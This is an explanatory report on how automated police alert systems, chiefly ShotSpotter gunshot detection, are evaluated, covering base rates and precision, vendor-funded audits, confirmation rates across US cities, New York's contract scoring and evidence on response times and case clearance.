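# Automated Police Alerts and AI Surveillance: What the Evaluations Show

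## What is an automated police alert, and how is one evaluated?

An automated police alert is a message from software telling police that an event, place or person may need their attention. Police have searched computer records for decades. For example, an officer who stops a car types in the licence plate and reads the result. An alert requires no search by the officer, because the software sends it automatically when certain data appear. In *Big Data Surveillance*, based on two and a half years of fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department, Brayne (2017) described this as a shift from query-based to alert-based systems and argued that it lets police watch far more people at once.

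The products differ, but their alerts follow similar steps. Software sorts through data from a sensor or database and flags what deserves attention. A person reviews the result, and a dispatcher or supervisor sends officers, who act and then record what they found.

Acoustic gunshot detection includes every step of an automated police alert. The main product, SoundThinking's ShotSpotter, uses microphones on lamp posts and buildings. EFF's *Gunshot Detection* explains that the software can locate a bang because the sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment. The system then sends a short recording, from two seconds before the bang to four seconds after, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*. A classifier discards sounds that are clearly something else. A SoundThinking employee listens to what remains, looks at the waveform,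 and either publishes an alert or dismisses the sound. The whole process takes less than 60 seconds, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*. Officers at the scene look for casings, damage, victims or witnesses. The alert is confirmed if they find evidence of gunfire, unfounded if they conclude that there was none, and unconfirmed if they find nothing either way.

Place-based prediction uses crime records instead of a sensor. PredPol, which Los Angeles adopted in 2012, used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark boxes about 500 feet across on a map, which officers received on paper at the start of a shift. Person-based prediction scores people. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, described in a review of predictive policing by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, rated residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. Live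 facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and sends an officer both pictures when two faces look similar enough.

The review step varies by system. ShotSpotter's reviewers work for the vendor. With facial recognition, the reviewer is usually the officer on the street, and British Transport Police (2026) promise in their policy that a person will always decide whether to approach someone. With a PredPol box, the check is mostly the patrol officer's own opinion of it, and Brayne heard many versions of "I already know where the crime's at." Human review doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90% of the time, which could mean that the classifier is very good or that the reviewers go along with it. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's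 output without enough checking. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray saw something similar in London's facial recognition trials, where officers showed a "presumption to intervene" once the system had flagged a face, according to Computer Weekly.

Unlike an automated alert system, a body-worn camera makes a recording from an officer's chest and need not classify anything or send anyone anywhere. Reformers wanted the cameras mainly to record the police. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, trace much of the spread of cameras in the United States to a series of shootings by officers, many of which bystanders had filmed. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Black Lives Matter then urged police to adopt cameras. Supporters expected both officers and civilians to behave better on camera, and the footage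 to settle disputes.

### How often is an alert right?

Suppose a city's microphones pick up 10,000 loud bangs, 100 of which are gunfire. The base rate, which is how common the target event is among everything the system examines, is 1%. If the system catches 95 of the 100 gunshots, its sensitivity, the share of real events it catches, is 95%. If it also mislabels 198 of the other 9,900 bangs as gunfire, its false positive rate, the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, is 2%.

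| | Gunfire | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Police receive 293 alerts and 95 of them are right. The precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 32%. About two alerts in three send officers to a firework or a backfiring car, even though the system makes a mistake on only one harmless bang in fifty. There are simply so many harmless bangs. A vendor could also truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, because it sorted 9,797 of the 10,000 sounds correctly. (A box that never raised an alert at all would score 99%.)

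The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *q* and base rate *π*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, expresses this in terms of the likelihood ratio, *s/q*, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a real event than a harmless one. Here it is 95% divided by 2%, or 47.5. For half its alerts to be right, a system needs a ratio of 99 at a base rate of 1%, but only 19 at a base rate of 5%. The same microphones would therefore be right 71% of the time in a neighbourhood where one bang in twenty is a gunshot. Because precision depends on where a system is used, a figure from one city may not apply in another.

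Britain's National Physical Laboratory tests facial recognition by two measures, which Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* defines. Sensitivity is how often the software identifies a person who is on the watchlist, and the false positive rate is how often it wrongly matches a person who is not. Neither gives the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera. People often conclude from a tiny false positive rate that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty, and the terminology makes this mistake easier. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies it as the prosecutor's fallacy, and it does the most damage when a system screens very large numbers of people for very few targets. In Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter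 Accuracy* (2022), the "false positive rate" is a share of published alerts, so it cannot be compared with the laboratory's figure of the same name.

Police are responsible for choosing the threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software raises an alert, and moving it trades one kind of error for another. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that with a lower threshold, police catch more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones, while a higher threshold has the reverse effect. Relabelling the scores does not remove this trade-off. Pollanen proves that a recalibration that keeps everyone in the same order of risk leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged.

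All of these measures require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what really happened, and getting it is the biggest problem in evaluating police technology. Testers know who is on the watchlist in a staged test, but nobody knows for certain whether a bang on a street at night was a shot. If officers find no casings, the sound may have been a firework, or the shooter may have used a revolver, which keeps its casings. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires a count of the shots the system missed, and residents do not report all gunfire. Crime forecasts are also hard to evaluate because the police response can affect the result. If officers go to a predicted spot and their presence deters a burglary, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. The forecast can also look right because officers made arrests there for offences they would have overlooked elsewhere.

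### Correct alerts, busier police, safer people

An evaluation can measure whether alerts are correct, whether they change what police do, and whether they make anyone safer. Police may arrive sooner, collect more evidence or stop more people because of an alert. A result on one of these measures does not establish the others. The imaginary system with 32% precision could save lives if a few of its 95 correct alerts brought an ambulance to someone whom no caller had reported. Even if every alert were correct, a system might save nobody, because neighbours might already have phoned and the shooter might already have left.

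*Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2024) separates process measures, such as guns recovered and ballistic evidence collected, from outcome measures of gun violence. The distinction matters because an accurate report of process measures alone can leave out whether gun violence changed. For example, *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) found that police recovered about 11% more guns in districts with the technology than in comparison districts, with no significant change in shootings.

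Vendors and auditors also disagree about what an evaluation should measure. After New York City's Comptroller audited the police department's contract for ShotSpotter, SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and had ignored whether the system makes police aware of gunfire in real time, helps them respond quickly and safely, and saves lives. The company has a point, since a count of correct alerts cannot show whether a victim survived. But its reply groups together police awareness, police response and survival, and good evidence that police learn of gunfire faster would not show that more victims survive. An evaluation of safety must also include the harm that alerts cause. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* includes critics' concerns that sending officers in response to fireworks leads to over-policing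 in minority neighbourhoods.

### Finding out what would have happened anyway

To learn whether a tool changes police behaviour or crime, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing crime before and after the tool was introduced gives only weak evidence. Crime rises and falls for many other reasons, and cities tend to buy a tool after a year of high crime, when crime would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

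A randomized controlled trial (RCT) deals with this by assigning the tool at random. In Washington, DC, Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned 1,189 police officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference larger than luck would explain can be attributed to the cameras. Some officers ignored their assignment, but the researchers still counted everyone in their assigned group, because officers who chose to wear a camera might have differed from the others from the start.

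A trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. A small study, or one of a rare event such as a fatal shooting, can easily miss a real benefit, so a finding of "no significant effect" is weak evidence that there was none. Ariel, Sutherland and Sherman calculated in *Preventing treatment spillover contamination in criminological field experiments* (2018) that a trial of about 2,000 officers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely officers differ from one another. The Washington trial was large by that standard.

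They objected to a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Police officers work together, so an officer without a camera often stands beside one who has one. If the camera restrains both of them, the gap between the groups shrinks and a real effect can disappear from the results. Ariel and colleagues concluded that this spillover had left conditions in the two groups "virtually identical." The trial's own figures suggest that the spillover was only partial. Roughly a third of calls drew only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third a mixture, so about half the calls attended by a control-group officer had no assigned camera present. However, incidents involving force, which matter most here, often draw several officers, so spillover was probably greater in those cases. Yokum and colleagues checked whether force and complaints changed across both groups once the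 cameras arrived, as they would if there were spillover, and found no change. That is reassuring, though the check is a before-and-after comparison. Assigning cameras by shift would keep the groups apart on any given day, but the same officer would then work both with and without a camera and might carry habits from one shift to the next.

Alert systems are often installed without random assignment. Chicago installed gunshot detection in eleven phases between 2012 and 2018, in places the police had chosen. A study of such a rollout is a quasi-experiment, and its quality depends on the comparison group. Connealy and colleagues built theirs with a method called synthetic control. No single district matched the ones with microphones, so they blended several that did not yet have them, weighting each (60% of one and 40% of another, say) until the blend resembled the district with microphones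 in earlier gun crime, poverty, arrests and other characteristics. They then compared how much the district and its blend changed once the microphones were running.

The blend can match only what the researchers measured, and it needs comparable districts to draw on. By the end, Chicago's system covered about 60% of the city's area and 80% of its fatal shootings, so few violent districts remained for comparison. Models that used only districts that never got the system often failed to produce an estimate, so the researchers relied on districts that would get it later. Their result deserves weight because the design was careful and used more than a decade of data, but it lacks the protection against unmeasured differences that random assignment would have given.

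### What "independent" means

Many evaluations of police technology are called "independent," and a reader can test that label by asking who paid, who held the data and who defined success. ShotSpotter commissioned the Edgeworth Analytics audit that confirmed an accuracy above 97%, and it also supplied the data. The audit counted an error only if a police client reported it and ShotSpotter's own review agreed. Edgeworth checked whether clients who rarely complain had inflated the result, and found that excluding the tenth of clients who reported the fewest errors changed it by less than 1%. But this check can't show how many wrong alerts the remaining clients never reported, perhaps because officers found nothing and drove on to the next call.

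An evaluation with outside funding may still depend on police data. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded the Chicago work, as one of the researchers recounts in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. The Chicago police supplied the crime data, and they had begun to track the system's detections only after several phases of the expansion. A financial stake is a clearer conflict of interest. The R Street Institute points out that several of the researchers behind the most favourable study of PredPol, from 2015, had an interest in the company.

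Researchers disagree about how much all this distorts results. Pooled analyses of crime-reduction trials have often found larger effects where evaluators were closely involved in the program, which could reflect bias or more careful delivery. Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel (2012) examined 42 policing studies in *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?* and found no such pattern. They suggested that a police experiment may need a researcher on hand to keep it running properly. But they measured involvement in the work, such as helping to design a strategy or monitor its delivery, which is different from owning part of the product.

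The Washington camera trial shows how insiders can limit the problem. Two of its three authors worked for the city, one of them in the police chief's office, and every outcome came from administrative records available to the department. Before they obtained the outcome data, they published a plan stating what they would measure and how, and two separate teams ran the analysis. The police still supplied the data, but nobody could switch unnoticed to a more flattering measure of success after seeing the results.

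## How often are gunshot alerts wrong?

A gunshot detector has to locate a bang and identify whether a gun made it. Locating the bang is mostly geometry, and ShotSpotter does it well. Identifying a gunshot is much harder, and most of the dispute over the system's accuracy is about this step.

### From bang to alert

*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by ShotSpotter's engineers, describes the company's network of 2 to 12 sensors per square kilometre. Each sensor is a small computer with a microphone and a GPS clock. Its software picks out sudden jumps in loudness and records when each one arrived, to within about a millisecond.

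Sound travels roughly 343 metres a second in mild weather. If one microphone picks up a bang a tenth of a second after another, it must be about 34 metres farther from the gun. For any two sensors,

$$d_1 - d_2 = c\,(t_1 - t_2)$$

where *d* is a sensor's distance from the gun, *t* is the time the sound reached it, and *c* is the speed of sound. The points on a map that satisfy this equation form a curve, a hyperbola. A third sensor adds another curve, and the gun was where the curves cross. Sometimes they cross twice, and then a fourth sensor settles the matter. Armies located enemy artillery this way in the First World War.

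In cities, sound bounces off buildings, and a late echo would make the calculated location of the gun wrong. ShotSpotter therefore installs more sensors than the minimum required to calculate a location. Its software finds the largest group of arrival times that are consistent with a single location and discards the rest. In simulations with six sensors, it located 96% of incidents to within 15 metres.

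To decide what made the noise, the software takes two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors and turns each clip into a picture made of 19 tiles. The tiles show the sound wave and its frequencies, as well as which sensors picked up the bang, the time of day and recent incidents nearby. A neural network built to recognise images classifies each picture, and the software combines the two results to minimise missed gunshots, even if that sends more false alarms to the human reviewer.

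Because the mosaic includes recent incidents, the network could rate the same bang as more likely to be gunfire on a street with many earlier alerts. That is reasonable in principle, since gunfire is more common in some places, but if the earlier alerts were wrong, they could make later mistakes more likely. Calhoun and colleagues don't say how much these tiles influence the result. The training data are a bigger worry, because the network learned from field recordings that human reviewers had labelled, and in the "vast majority of cases" nobody had casings or video to check the label against. ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that its reviewers agree with the machine more than 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because a network trained this way learns to predict what a reviewer will say.

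The reviewer considers the recording, its waveform, the number of sensors involved and the direction of the sound. In New York in June 2023, an average of 43 seconds passed between the bang and the alert, according to the New York City Comptroller. The alert gives a location and the number of rounds, and notes whether the reviewer suspects several shooters or an automatic weapon. New York officers receive it on their phones. In Chicago, an analyst in a police district office reported it to the city's emergency dispatch centre, which sent officers. The company doesn't promise to detect shots fired indoors, with a silencer, or from a very small-calibre gun.

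### A test with real guns

In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places around the city. They fired 324 rounds in 162 incidents, some of them single shots and some bursts of three. Calhoun and colleagues report that ShotSpotter detected all 162 incidents and located 96.9% of them within 25 metres.

All of the paper's authors worked for ShotSpotter and owned part of it, as they disclose. They also published recordings and arrival times so that other researchers could check the locations, which makes the result easier to trust. But the conditions were favourable, because the police ran the test on a still, cold night after the leaves had fallen, and Pittsburgh has an unusually dense network of sensors. VerBruggen (2025), in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a review for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, cites tests elsewhere in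 which gunshot detectors caught from 70% of the shots (St. Louis) to more than 99% (Charleston).

The test's main limitation is that the Pittsburgh police fired only guns. An alarm that went off at every loud noise would also have caught all 162 incidents. The test measured sensitivity, but it didn't include fireworks or backfiring cars, so it can't show how often the system mistakes such noises for gunfire (the false positive rate).

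### Where the 97% comes from

ShotSpotter advertises 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate. Both figures count only errors that police departments report and ShotSpotter's own review upholds, so any alert that nobody reports as wrong counts as correct. An error may be an alert when there was no gunfire, a real shot that the system dismissed or missed, or a shot placed more than 25 metres from its true location.

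Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy that ShotSpotter hired to audit its figures, confirmed the company's calculations. For 2019 to 2021, it found an accuracy of 97.69% and a false-alert rate of 0.36% across about 672,000 alerts. Its staff checked that the monthly scorecards ShotSpotter sends to customers matched the underlying records, then recalculated the rates. They did not listen to recordings or visit scenes, and their only evidence about each alert was what ShotSpotter and its customers had already recorded.

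Suppose a department receives 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are caused by fireworks. Officers responding to those 300 usually find nothing and leave, and the department reports only four of them as mistakes. By ShotSpotter's method, which counts only reported mistakes, the false positive rate is 0.4%.

Edgeworth ran one test that left out the customers who rarely complain. In another, it assumed that these customers had complained as often as the customer at the 10th percentile, and that every additional complaint was justified. This lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the customer at the 10th percentile complains only slightly more often than they do, and nearly all departments may report only a small fraction of their false alerts.

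Police departments may underreport false alerts. These make up only about a sixth of the errors in Edgeworth's figures, and the rest are mostly shots that the system missed or put in the wrong place. A department will certainly notice when someone is shot and no alert arrives, but it has much less reason to notice, or spend time reporting, that officers went to a street corner and found nothing.

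Critics in computing and forensic science argue that complaints can't replace testing. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, say the company has never reported false positive and false negative rates under realistic conditions. They recommend IEEE 1012, an engineering standard used for medical devices and aircraft. Under this standard, testers whose staff, management and budget are independent of the developer's would check the system against documented requirements. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, asks for validation tests of the whole method, verification of the algorithm and a separate analysis of the human reviewers' errors.

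These critics have interests too. Max runs the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and two of the three people who wrote the software paper test software for a living. Their point about missing tests is still sound, and the Edgeworth audit doesn't resolve it. Their argument is weaker when they treat alerts without evidence as false alerts. Max, for example, cites the 89% of investigations in which officers found no evidence of gunfire as a sign that the technology is unreliable, but officers can also find no evidence after a real shot.

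### What officers find

Several cities have counted how often officers find evidence after an alert. The largest count, in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers filed a report of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The dispatch centre had recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and leaving those out raises the share to 10.9%. Matthews and colleagues write that police found no evidence of a gun crime in 45,620 cases, but that figure includes the alerts with no recorded outcome. The Inspector General's count of gun-related crimes also includes illegal possession, so officers may sometimes have arrested a person with a gun who hadn't fired it.

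SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the Inspector General audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data. The company is right that the 9% is not an accuracy rate, and the Inspector General acknowledged the problems with the data. But the missing outcomes can't explain why evidence was so rare, because it was almost as rare among the alerts with a recorded outcome.

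Durham, North Carolina, is a more useful comparison because its police tracked emergency calls in the same way. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) studied a one-year pilot in three square miles of the city. It counted a shooting as confirmed if officers found evidence and filed a criminal incident report.

| How police learned of the gunfire | Notifications | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
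|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 8.8% |
| 911 call only | 408 | 113 | 27.7% |
| Both | 214 | 96 | 44.9% |

Police didn't confirm most 911 calls about gunfire either. A low confirmation rate therefore partly reflects how little evidence gunfire often leaves and how hard officers look for it. But police confirmed calls from residents three times as often as alerts that came without a call. ShotSpotter may raise more false alarms than people do, or people may call about the worst shootings, which leave casings and victims, and ignore a single distant shot. The Durham data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and Cook and Soliman say they have no way to estimate how many alerts were false.

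Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, had higher confirmation rates. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) estimates that police could link at most about 24% of alerts without a 911 call to a confirmed shooting (183 of 771). For alerts with a call, the share was 67% (137 of 204). The police spreadsheet behind these estimates had no column for confirmation, so the evaluation counted an alert as confirmed if officers had entered any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or report. If only shell casings count as confirmation, the share for alerts without a call falls to 16.5%.

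The spread between cities is wide:

| City and period | Alerts counted | Share with evidence | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, eight months of 2022–23 | All alerts | 8–20% | Physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call |
| Chicago, 2020–21 | 50,176 | 9% | Report of a gun-related crime |
| Durham, 2022–23 | 1,039 | 16% | Evidence and a criminal incident report |
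| Fayetteville, 2023–25 | 975 | 33% | Any entry for evidence, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a report |
| Winston-Salem, from 2021 | About 3,700 | 43% | "Distinct evidence of gunfire" |
| Houston, 2020–21 | All alerts | About 20% | An offence report |
| Indianapolis, 2022 | All alerts, two brands | 8% | Recovered evidence |

The last three rows come from VerBruggen's review. The cities counted different things and their police search differently, so the fivefold gap between Winston-Salem and Indianapolis doesn't mean the microphones work that much better in Winston-Salem. VerBruggen describes some departments where officers check briefly for victims or people running away, and others where they get out of the car, canvass the neighbours and sometimes bring dogs trained to find casings. A department that searches harder will confirm more alerts even if the alerts are no better.

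VerBruggen reads the evidence more favourably than the critics do, because police rarely prove an alert wrong. In Winston-Salem they did so for only 40 alerts, about 1%. But it is hard to prove that nobody fired a gun. A single casing can confirm a shot, whereas to prove that a firework caused the alert, an officer has to find its remains or somebody who admits to lighting it. The low rate of proven mistakes is therefore consistent with either an accurate system or an inaccurate one whose mistakes are hard to prove.

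In a partly randomised trial of 17 acoustic sensors in Philadelphia, summarised by Gettleman and Kendall, gunshot-related incidents rose by 259% over eight months, with no significant rise in confirmed shootings. The partial randomisation gives good reason to think the sensors caused the extra police work. But it can't show whether the extra incidents were fireworks or real shots that left no trace, because the researchers depended on what officers found.

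ShotSpotter also misses real gunfire. In Durham, it detected 60% of the confirmed gunfire in the pilot area, and only 26 of the 52 shootings in which someone was wounded or killed. Residents called 911 about 50 of those 52. The system isn't meant to detect shots inside buildings or vehicles, which explains some of the misses, but Cook and Soliman attribute eight to failures. A reviewer wrongly decided that three weren't gunshots, the system registered no signal for four, and it gave the wrong location for one. Even if the other 18 missed shootings were all beyond what the system is designed to detect, it detected only 26 of the remaining 34, or 76%. The sample is small, but that rate is well below the 100% in Pittsburgh.

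### Between 13% and 95%

New York's figures show how little the counts reveal about precision. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122, declared 47 unfounded, and could not say what had happened in the remaining 771. If *u* is the share of those 771 that really were gunfire, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{122 + 771u}{940}$$

If none were gunfire, precision was 13%. If all were, it was 95%. At one half, it was 54%.

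Critics tend to quote the low figure of 13% and supporters the high figure of 95%, but neither is plausible as the true rate. The low figure assumes that all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, which would mean officers found evidence every time someone really fired a gun. The alerts came in the month before the Fourth of July, yet the high figure assumes that none of the 771 was a firework.

In its reply to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) disputed the low estimates of accuracy, arguing that police may not find evidence of real gunfire. Shooters run away with their guns. Revolvers don't eject casings, a person firing from a car may leave the casings inside it, and some shooters pick them up because police can use them to link crimes. Wounded people may leave before officers arrive, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also attached recordings from alerts that New York police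 never confirmed, which it says contain obvious gunfire.

All of this is good evidence that *u* is greater than zero, but it doesn't show how much greater. The company chose the recordings, and a few clear examples don't rule out many fireworks among the rest. Revolvers can explain only a little, since VerBruggen puts them at about 7% of the crime guns that US authorities trace. The police department says later investigation may confirm more shootings. That is likely, but the Comptroller's auditors couldn't test it because the department doesn't track those confirmations.

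SoundThinking also argues that the lack of a 911 call doesn't show an alert was false, because 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported. Some estimates of unreported gunfire are circular, though. The best known, from a 2016 study of Washington, DC, is that residents report only about 12% of gunfire incidents to 911. The study used ShotSpotter's own data to count the gunfire, so if ShotSpotter mistook fireworks for gunshots and residents didn't call 911 about them, they were counted as unreported gunfire.

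The 13% isn't a firm minimum, because New York police count a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation. Of the 122 confirmed alerts, 89 had such a call. A neighbour can mistake a firework for a gunshot, and the published figures don't show how many of the 89 had other evidence.

Counting every unconfirmed alert as real gunfire still leaves the 5% of the month's alerts that officers declared unfounded, ten times the 0.5% that ShotSpotter advertises. New York may have had an unusually bad month, or its officers may have dismissed some real shots, but it is at least as likely that police departments seldom report unfounded alerts to the company.

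Police resolved 169 of the alerts, and 122 of those, or 72%, were gunfire. The share among all alerts, including the unconfirmed ones, is probably lower. Casings seem easier to find than proof of a firework, so police would resolve a larger share of real shots than of false alarms.

A better estimate would require finding out what caused each alert in a random sample of unconfirmed alerts. Researchers could put temporary cameras over the streets in part of a coverage area, wait for alerts and check the footage to see what made each noise. With a sample of 200 unconfirmed alerts, they could estimate the share of the month's alerts that were real gunshots to within about six percentage points, if the footage showed the cause of every alert in the sample. The cameras would also record some of the gunshots that the system missed.

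A cheaper test could use recordings that ShotSpotter already has. Outside experts would listen to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts mixed with recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks, without being told which was which. Their mistakes on the known sounds would show how far to trust their judgment of the unconfirmed alerts. Staged tests should include fireworks and other bangs as well as guns, at times not disclosed to the company's reviewers. A staged test alone would not show what share of alerts are real gunfire, because that also depends on how common gunfire is in the area.

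Unresolved alerts also take up police time. The Comptroller's auditors estimated that in June 2023 officers spent 427 hours, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts, on the 818 alerts they did not confirm, assuming only one officer attended each. The auditors call this potential waste, but how much was wasted depends on *u*, since searching after a real shot is ordinary police work even when officers find nothing.

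### The score in New York's contract

New York's contract with ShotSpotter has an accuracy target, but the formula behind it leaves out false alerts. Since March 2022, the company has had to score at least 90% in each borough on

$$\frac{\text{published}}{\text{published} + \text{missed} + \text{false negatives}}$$

"Published" means all the alerts sent to police. "Missed" shootings are confirmed outdoor shootings that the sensors failed to detect. "False negatives" are shootings that the system detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. If the company falls short in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough.

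The formula would measure sensitivity if every published alert were a real gunshot. In Manhattan in January 2022, shortly before the target took effect, ShotSpotter published 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, so its score was 102/122, or 84%. If it had also published 100 alerts for fireworks, its score would have risen to 202/222, or 91%, and it would have met the target.

False alerts inflate the score even when nobody adds them on purpose. If only half of the 102 alerts in January were real, the system caught 51 of 71 known shootings, which is 72% rather than 84%. The formula also counts a shooting as missed only if police learned of it some other way and told the company, so gunfire that the microphones missed and no one reported doesn't lower the score.

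The audit contains no evidence that ShotSpotter published doubtful sounds to meet its target, but the formula creates an incentive to do so. Reviewers have less than a minute to decide about an ambiguous bang, and the company can lose money if they dismiss a gunshot but not if they publish a firework as gunfire.

The 90% target did expose a weakness in Manhattan, where ShotSpotter scored below it in 8 of the 12 months of 2022. The company blamed noise, construction and dense buildings in Harlem, where it then moved and replaced sensors. By the first half of 2023 it was above 90% in every borough, but police confirmed only 8% to 13% of alerts in those same months. July 2022, which the auditors picked because it had the lowest contract score of fiscal year 2023 (July 2022 to June 2023), had the highest confirmation rate of any month they examined, at 20%. Eight hand-picked months aren't enough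 to show why the two measures moved in opposite directions. Reviewers may have become more willing to publish alerts, or there may have been fewer shootings among the same number of loud noises.

The Comptroller recommended a standard that takes unconfirmed alerts into account. The police department said it was open to improvements but that the auditors hadn't proposed a specific measure. Judging the vendor by the confirmation rate would be unfair, because that rate depends on how well officers search and whether witnesses talk. A fairer contract would keep a target for missed shootings, counting only real gunfire as a success. It would also add a target for precision, based on a random sample of alerts that someone outside the company has checked.

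## Do gunshot alerts reduce shootings, solve cases or save lives?

Researchers have found fairly good evidence that gunshot alerts in some cities get police to the scene faster and help them find more casings, but little evidence that the alerts help police solve more cases, reduce shootings or save lives. A detector that often sends police to fireworks might still be worth having if it helped them catch shooters or reach wounded people in time. Supporters expect it to do both, because the alert reaches police before any 911 call and gives a more exact location. They expect officers who arrive sooner to find more casings and witnesses, solve more shootings, arrest people who would have fired again and get wounded people to hospital faster.

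### Response times

In Kansas City, half of all alerts came at least 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire, Eric Piza writes in Vital City. In more than a quarter of cases, the alert and the call placed the gunfire on streets that did not cross.

In a federally funded report on Kansas City and Chicago, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) used GPS records to time patrol cars from when they came within 500 metres of the reported gunfire until they parked. When nobody had been hit, Kansas City officers took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 after a 911 call, a difference of about two minutes. In Chicago they took 139 and 149 seconds, a difference of ten seconds.

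These figures cover only the end of the drive and the search for the right spot. They leave out how much earlier police receive an alert than a call, and any wait for a free patrol car. The alerts also came from the 3.5 square miles covered by Kansas City's sensors, while the calls came from a much wider area, so part of the two-minute gap may reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

Findings on response times vary elsewhere. Piza and colleagues' review of earlier research includes a study of Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, Virginia, where police responded 14% to 28% faster to alerts than to calls. In St. Louis, a first evaluation found faster responses to alerts, but a second, after the city had expanded the system, found slower dispatch and travel. Dawson Kinsman and colleagues' 2026 study of Detroit found no difference in response times, two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation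 (2026).

Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, defended ShotSpotter in the Detroit Free Press' *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (2026). He reported that the average time from alert to arrival fell from 8 minutes 8 seconds in 2024 to 6 minutes 49 seconds in 2025. Officers got faster at answering alerts, but the sensors were running in both years, so the figures don't show how quickly officers would have arrived without the alerts.

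Comparing alerts with calls also leaves out gunfire that nobody reports. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* argues that without sensors, police never respond to such gunfire. This is fair, and its importance depends on how much gunfire goes unreported. The company puts that share at about 90% in Detroit, whereas Bettison says that only 24.5% of alerts in 2025 came without a 911 call. If residents reported only a tenth of the gunfire, most correct alerts should come without a call. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though the company and the police may be counting different things.

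### Evidence and solved cases

Piza and colleagues compared 1,597 Kansas City street segments with gunshot sensors to a synthetic control, a weighted blend of segments elsewhere in the city. Over the next seven years, police collected 476 pieces of ballistic evidence on the covered streets, 30% more than the 365 in the comparison group.

Police also collected 30% more evidence than expected in the quarter-mile ring just outside the covered area. Piza and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that spread to nearby streets, but something else could have increased evidence collection in that part of the city. The increase in the ring began around early 2015, more than two years after the sensors went live and soon after police opened a new gun intelligence centre.

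Connealy and colleagues found that police in Chicago recovered about 11% more guns in districts covered by gunshot sensors. The odds of recovering a gun after a fatal shooting in the city were 45% higher where sensors were running, but there was no clear difference for non-fatal shootings. In Kansas City, sensors made no significant difference to the evidence police recovered when someone had been shot, so much of the extra evidence there probably came from gunfire that hit nobody. Casings from such gunfire can still be useful if they link a gun to another crime. Alaina De Biasi, a criminologist who studied Detroit's gun intelligence centre, told City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, that gunshot detection increases the available evidence. Her research suggests that police solve more cases when they analyse casings promptly.

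So far, the extra evidence has not led to a measurable rise in solved cases. Piza and colleagues compared shootings in covered areas with similar shootings elsewhere or before the sensors arrived:

| Shootings | Number with sensors running | Odds that police solved the case | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, fatal | 109 | 48% higher | 13% lower to 154% higher |
| Kansas City, non-fatal | 391 | 7% higher | 20% lower to 43% higher |
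| Chicago, fatal | 1,042 | 2% lower | 22% lower to 24% higher |
| Chicago, non-fatal | 9,338 | 9% higher | 3% lower to 22% higher |

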